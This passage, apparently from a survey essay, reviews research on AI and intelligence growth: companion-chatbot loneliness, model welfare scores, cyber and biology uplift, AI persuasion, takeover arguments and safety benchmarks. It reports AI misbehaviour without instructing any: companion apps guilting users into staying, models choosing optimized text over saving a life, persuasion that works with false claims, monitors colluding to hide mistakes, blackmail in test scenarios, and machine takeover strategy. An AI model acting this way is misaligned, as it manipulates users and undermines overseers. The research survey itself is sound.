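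Talking to the chatbot by voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and dependent than using text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Whatever the format, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. The researchers didn't assign how much people used it, though, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

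*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, followed 183 people who for three weeks either chatted daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on users' social lives. A follow-up four weeks later, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot.

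Three weeks may be too short to show much. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The companionship may not be the cause, since people whose lives are getting worse may both withdraw from others and turn to a chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) also describes mixed results, with relief from loneliness in some studies and lower wellbeing among intensive users in another, particularly those with little offline support.

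Better chatbots would not necessarily make people happier, and some companies may not be trying to make them happier. One audit found that five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt to keep users from leaving, and that the tactics worked. A more able designer at such a company might make an app that is harder to leave.

### Pleasure and pain in language models

Researchers studying machines' own welfare have started with "functional" states, which play the role in a model's behaviour that pleasure and pain play in ours, whether or not the model feels anything.

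The largest study so far is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, from 2026. Its researchers showed models pairs of conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made the model happier. They used the answers to calculate a score for each kind of conversation, with zero separating good from bad. Creative work scored 1.32, debugging code 0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63.

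In the study, different measures of wellbeing agreed more closely in larger models, which suggests that whatever they measure becomes more definite as models grow. But in model families from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the larger model also had a larger share of clearly negative conversations. If this share measures unhappiness, then H falls as general ability rises.

A larger model may just be better at detecting unpleasant conversations. The share also depends on which conversations the researchers include, and a set with fewer insults would make every model look happier. The result is therefore weak evidence that more capable systems will be miserable, but it gives no reason to expect that they will be happy.

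The Center's researchers also tested something close to Chalmers's offshoots. They adjusted images, pixel by pixel, until models preferred them as strongly as possible. The images look like noise to people, but models shown them reported being happier and gave more cheerful answers to other questions. The lead researcher, Richard Ren, described the method to Fortune (2026) as "a very simple optimization process." Fortune also reports that some models showed signs resembling addiction. In contrived choices, models chose a text made in a similar way over saving a human life.

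Designers can already raise a model's wellbeing score easily. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, giving the model the image it prefers might really be good for it. Someone who thinks welfare requires friendship or achievement would be unlikely to call a system fixated on noise a success.

### What the scores may be measuring

These scores may also not reflect pleasure or pain of any kind. Iwan Williams (2026), a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examines the Center's study and two others in *Do bots feel bad?* He accepts that each found internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength and respond predictably to circumstances. But preferences and beliefs can have all of these properties too. For example, a calm chess player can follow exactly how well a game is going without feeling much about it.

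The best evidence for something like pain is that models tended to end the kinds of conversations they rated as unhappy when the Center's researchers gave them the option. Williams suggests another explanation, that models learn which conversations are inappropriate and then both end them and rate them as unhappy. The Center's researchers didn't test whether models try to prolong the conversations they rate as happy. None of the three studies tested whether a model acts to change its own state, as a person with a headache does by taking a painkiller.

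In the second study, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions. The main difference between the patterns had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. However, the model used the same patterns for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. It could therefore keep track of an emotion without feeling it, as a novelist can with a character's grief.

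In the third study, researchers trained a small model to find its way through a maze with good and bad squares. When they artificially strengthened the activity linked to bad squares, the model began to express doubt about its answers to unrelated questions and refused more requests. The same thing happened in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training had used something already present in the model. Williams thinks this activity may track progress towards a goal, which people can also do without feeling pleasure.

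Later work has filled some of the gaps. Williams cites an experiment by Gilg and colleagues in which strengthening one internal pattern made a model with 27 billion parameters choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided. The same method did not work in a model with 122 billion. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found that 25 models, ranging from quite small ones with 2 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, have a pattern that corresponds to statements about pain. The paper avoids the word "suffering" because suffering plausibly requires conscious experience.

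Language models learned from text in which people describe their pleasures and pains in great detail. A model could therefore need to represent pain internally to predict what people write, and could talk about pain convincingly, without feeling any. Asking models about their own welfare doesn't help much. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave models a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose, personal growth and similar goods, and small changes to the prompts changed the answers.

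Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measurement. They propose checking whether several measures agree, whether the state predicts behaviour in other settings, and whether a model trained to have a different level of welfare still behaves differently from the original when both continue the same conversation. They expect welfare-like states to become more robust as models acquire more coherent goals, but a robust state can still be a bad one. If more able systems become capable of greater happiness, they may also become capable of greater misery, and which they get would depend on how people build and treat them.

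### Understanding happiness

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce thinks that full intelligence includes an understanding of conscious states, whereas this section has so far treated happiness as separate from intelligence. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" has six parts, including a unified self, the ability to take other minds' perspectives, a sense of what matters, and the ability to explore and reason about states of consciousness such as dreams, humour and psychedelic experience. He says that only the sixth part, the rule-following and mathematical skill that IQ tests measure, clearly speeds up as computers get faster, and he calls the picture "murkier" for the other five.

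By this standard, a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still lack most of what intelligence is. This is partly a matter of definition, and Pearce says that any definition of intelligence is a stipulation. But he also raises the practical question of whether a machine could relieve suffering without knowing what suffering is like. It probably could, up to a point. Doctors treat pains they have never had, and surgeons used anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they work. It would be harder for such a machine to judge whether a kind of experience no human has had is worth having, because there would be no reports to learn from.

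A person can also understand a state without being in it or wanting others to be in it. A torturer, for example, needs to know a good deal about pain, but uses that knowledge to cause it. So even an explosion in all six of Pearce's abilities might not make anyone happier.

Pearce expects a slower, biological explosion, in which parents choose their children's genes and both intelligence and wellbeing rise over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Happiness would grow over the generations because most parents want happy children, but a company choosing its next AI model may not care whether the model is happy.

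## Weapons, persuasion, power and peace

Many buyers want a machine that can break into computers or change people's minds, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Chalmers's list of abilities includes creating weapons, taking over the world and bringing about world peace. It would be good if the first two were only weakly linked to G, the capacity that amplifies itself, because an intelligence explosion that increased them without improving peacemaking could easily do more harm than good.

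### Breaking into computers

Cyber attack consists largely of reading and writing code, so if any ability rises with G, this one should. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends.

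General software skill has grown at a similar rate. AISI calculates from METR's measurements that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is what one would expect if skill at cyberattacks is mostly programming skill, though companies may also have trained their models on security work.

AISI also has models attack two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and on the other, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them, so the results don't show how it would do against a real, defended system.

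Defenders can use the same skill to look for flaws before attackers do, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding them. But defenders also have to repair every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that is still open. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital's software and the staff fix 99 percent of them, ten remain. Attackers and defenders could therefore improve equally and the hospital could still be worse off, at least until repairs become as quick as attacks.

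### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Language models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and experiment planning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help beginners in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups got goals but no instructions.

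In the AI group, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) in the internet group. These numbers are far too small to show a difference either way. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI did help people get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the study tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

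The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AISI found a much larger effect on a different task. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two results are compatible because planning is the part of the work that a language model can do for someone.

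Models' knowledge of biology has risen with their general ability, but beginners' success at lab work has risen much less. This gap gives little protection against people who already have the manual skills. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain far more from AI than a student who has never held a pipette, and the trial didn't include trained biologists. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

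### Changing people's minds

Persuasion doesn't need a laboratory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

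| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

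AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and pace, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

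Persuasion rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Slowing AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it 4.2 points less persuasive. If the pattern continued, tripling the claims to more than 100 would add only about four points, and a person can read only so much in 14 minutes. A far more intelligent system might find a better method than making more claims, but there is no sign of one in these experiments. On this evidence, AI's persuasiveness could rise steeply until it is a little above that of the best humans, and then rise more slowly.

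When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a chatbot that someone consults every day could keep renewing its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying such systems could decide which positions the systems argue for. That would give the companies power even if everyone had equal access to the systems.

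### Planning to take over

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a machine take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He argues that a system with the ability to improve its own intelligence could use it to acquire the other five. That ability is a case of Chalmers's H′, the capacity to build an ability, in which the machine builds the new abilities in itself.

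In 2022 two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued that long-range strategy gains little from more intelligence. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The further ahead one looks, the less predictable events become. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules of thumb over days but not over months, and politics and business are similar.
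2. Past some point, then, a more intelligent planner doesn't plan much better.
3. AI will have its greatest advantage in work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or the design of a bridge.
4. People can use AI for all such work. A machine that tried to seize power would therefore face people with excellent AI engineers and security experts of their own.

Barak and Edelman support step 2 with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. The heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent if leading an organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly.

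The Swedish scores are weak evidence. Experience, contacts and luck also determine who runs a company, and boards may not choose the best candidates. In the same data, leaders' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests intelligence helps. The best leaders may also be exceptional in ways the army didn't test.

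The comparison with weather is also incomplete, because a general who can forecast storms one day further ahead than the enemy may win the war even if neither can forecast a month ahead. Some long-range plans also need few predictions. Acquiring money and computing power, then using them to acquire more, can work in many different futures. A commenter on the essay added that a machine needs only one long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists.

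Step 4 depends on people being able to trust their AI helpers. If people rely on AI systems to watch for dangerous behaviour in other AI systems, and all of them were trained in similar ways, the monitors may have the same faults as the systems they watch. People who can't judge the monitors' work themselves might not discover those faults until they mattered.

The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, and compared manipulating people to talking a dog out of a bone. The persuasion experiments are evidence against this view, though AI's lead came mainly from speed. So far, the evidence fits their view of strategy better. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did days of competent engineering but planned their projects badly. However, the test lasted only six days, and a proper test of multi-year plans would take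 years.

### Whether protection keeps up

Some protective qualities are abilities, such as recognising a dangerous request, and others are dispositions, such as telling the truth when a lie would be easier. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked which of these qualities had risen with general ability in the chat models of the time. They gave each of 26 models a general ability score based on 12 ordinary tests, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety tests. Higher safety results mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse.

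| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (two tests) | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Avoiding bias between social groups (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

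More capable models knew more about ethics but didn't behave better. Ren and colleagues warn that this difference may not hold for every test. Their main concern is "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. For Chalmers's question, the high correlations are good news, since those qualities improve without special effort, but qualities with low or negative correlations could fall behind.

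These models are old now, and newer results are less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at practical tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 40 models instead of 21, the second correlation shrank to −0.16. Both the −0.44 and its change to −0.16 could be due to chance. In another comparison, seven models seemed to show a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the trade-off disappeared when Wang and colleagues looked at 18.

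In the same study, models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests, but does not prove, that safe behaviour depends more on what developers do than on how capable their models are. It is also consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents reduced faults such as sycophancy once they had tests to work on.

"Safety" may not be a single capacity that could rise or fall. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. One popular bias test ranked them more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, so a company that reports only that test may be reporting how well its model reasons.

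A weak model can also look safe because it fails at the harm it attempts. One of the tests Wang and colleagues used, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks and counts both refusals and failures as safe. Of 18 models, a small one that did poorly on science questions scored highest. Conversely, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. Even a constant refusal rate becomes less reassuring as models improve. If a model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests, the one it answers matters little when its help is poor but could be disastrous when its help is excellent.

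### Negotiation and peace

The ability that comes closest to bringing peace is probably negotiating agreements that both sides keep. Common tests measure this ability poorly. To save computing power, for example, Desai and colleagues left out every test with more than one exchange, so none of their 56 tests could involve real bargaining.

A simple model of bargaining shows what better AI negotiators could change. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 40 to each side (a 50% chance of 100, minus 10). Both therefore prefer any division that gives each side more than 40 to going to war.

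Now suppose each country believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. AI could prevent this war by producing the same forecast for both governments, if both trusted it, but each might suspect that the forecast from the other's system was a bluff.

Better forecasts don't help keep the peace if power is shifting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Their chances of winning are even today, but both know that one will have an 80 percent chance next year because its AI is improving faster. That country could then expect 70 from fighting and would accept nothing less, which would leave its rival with at most 30. The rival can expect 40 from fighting now, so it does better to fight unless the rising country can commit to today's terms. An intelligence explosion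 led by one country would shift power very fast, so it could make peace harder even as AI negotiators improve. AI might also help countries make such commitments, for instance by monitoring an agreement, but only if both sides trust the monitor.

Cooperation between AI systems can also harm people. Two pricing programs that cooperate may keep prices high, and a system assigned to check another's work may help it hide mistakes. An explosion in the ability to cooperate would help people only if the systems cooperated with people as well as with each other.

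### The argument from unequal links

An explosion could be worse if dangerous abilities are tightly linked to G and protective ones are loosely linked than if everything rises together. Suppose G grows by 10 percent per generation, attack skill rises in proportion to G, and protective skill follows the logarithmic link from the earlier table. Suppose also that attacks become catastrophic when attack skill reaches twice the human level, and that defenders can stop them once protective skill reaches the same level. Attack skill gets there in generation 8 and protective skill in generation 25, so people would be exposed to catastrophic attacks for 17 generations before defenders could stop them.

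With equal links there would be no such period. The period lasts 17 years if a generation takes a year, and 17 months if a generation takes a month. A faster explosion shortens the dangerous period but also gives governments less time to respond. Slow philosophical progress could add to the problem, since people would have to decide how to use new powers before AI could help them think it through.

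But equal growth isn't safe in itself, because it includes growth in the ability to seize power. Uneven growth is a problem only when the abilities that protect people lag behind. A system that is brilliant at AI research but poor at strategy and persuasion is probably less dangerous than one that is brilliant at all three. The safest kind of system might be one whose gains in AI research bring little gain in the other abilities on Bostrom's list.

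For such cases, Bostrom proposes *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. He assumes that most important technologies will arrive eventually if research continues. On that view, people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, but not which ones they end up living with. In the example above, getting protective skill to the required level ten generations earlier would cut the dangerous period from 17 generations to seven.

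The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. A tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the laboratory skills for making vaccines overlap with those for making weapons. Ren and colleagues, who apply the same idea to AI safety research, found that plausible arguments did not reliably predict which safety qualities would improve with general ability. They recommend measuring the correlation first.

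Work on one technology can also bring another closer. Bostrom's example is simulating a human brain on a computer. Some people hope this would be a safer route to machine intelligence, since the result would have human values. But engineers might learn enough from the research to build something only partly like a brain, with none of those values, before anyone completed a faithful copy.

Slowing a technology down usually requires rivals to agree, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Speeding up protection is easier to do alone. Barak and Edelman favour work on provably secure software, partly because it would also protect people against ordinary criminals. A bank could therefore pay for this work even if it had no opinion on whether machines might take over the world.

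How far developers can follow Bostrom's advice also depends on why AI abilities rise together. If one underlying ability raises them all, as in Epoch's deep world, a company can't improve its models' programming without also improving their hacking, so it can only restrict who uses the models. Restricted access can give defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws, but AISI expects that others may gain access over time. In the contingent world, companies could leave many dangerous skills out of training, but they would have to pay separately for each protective skill.
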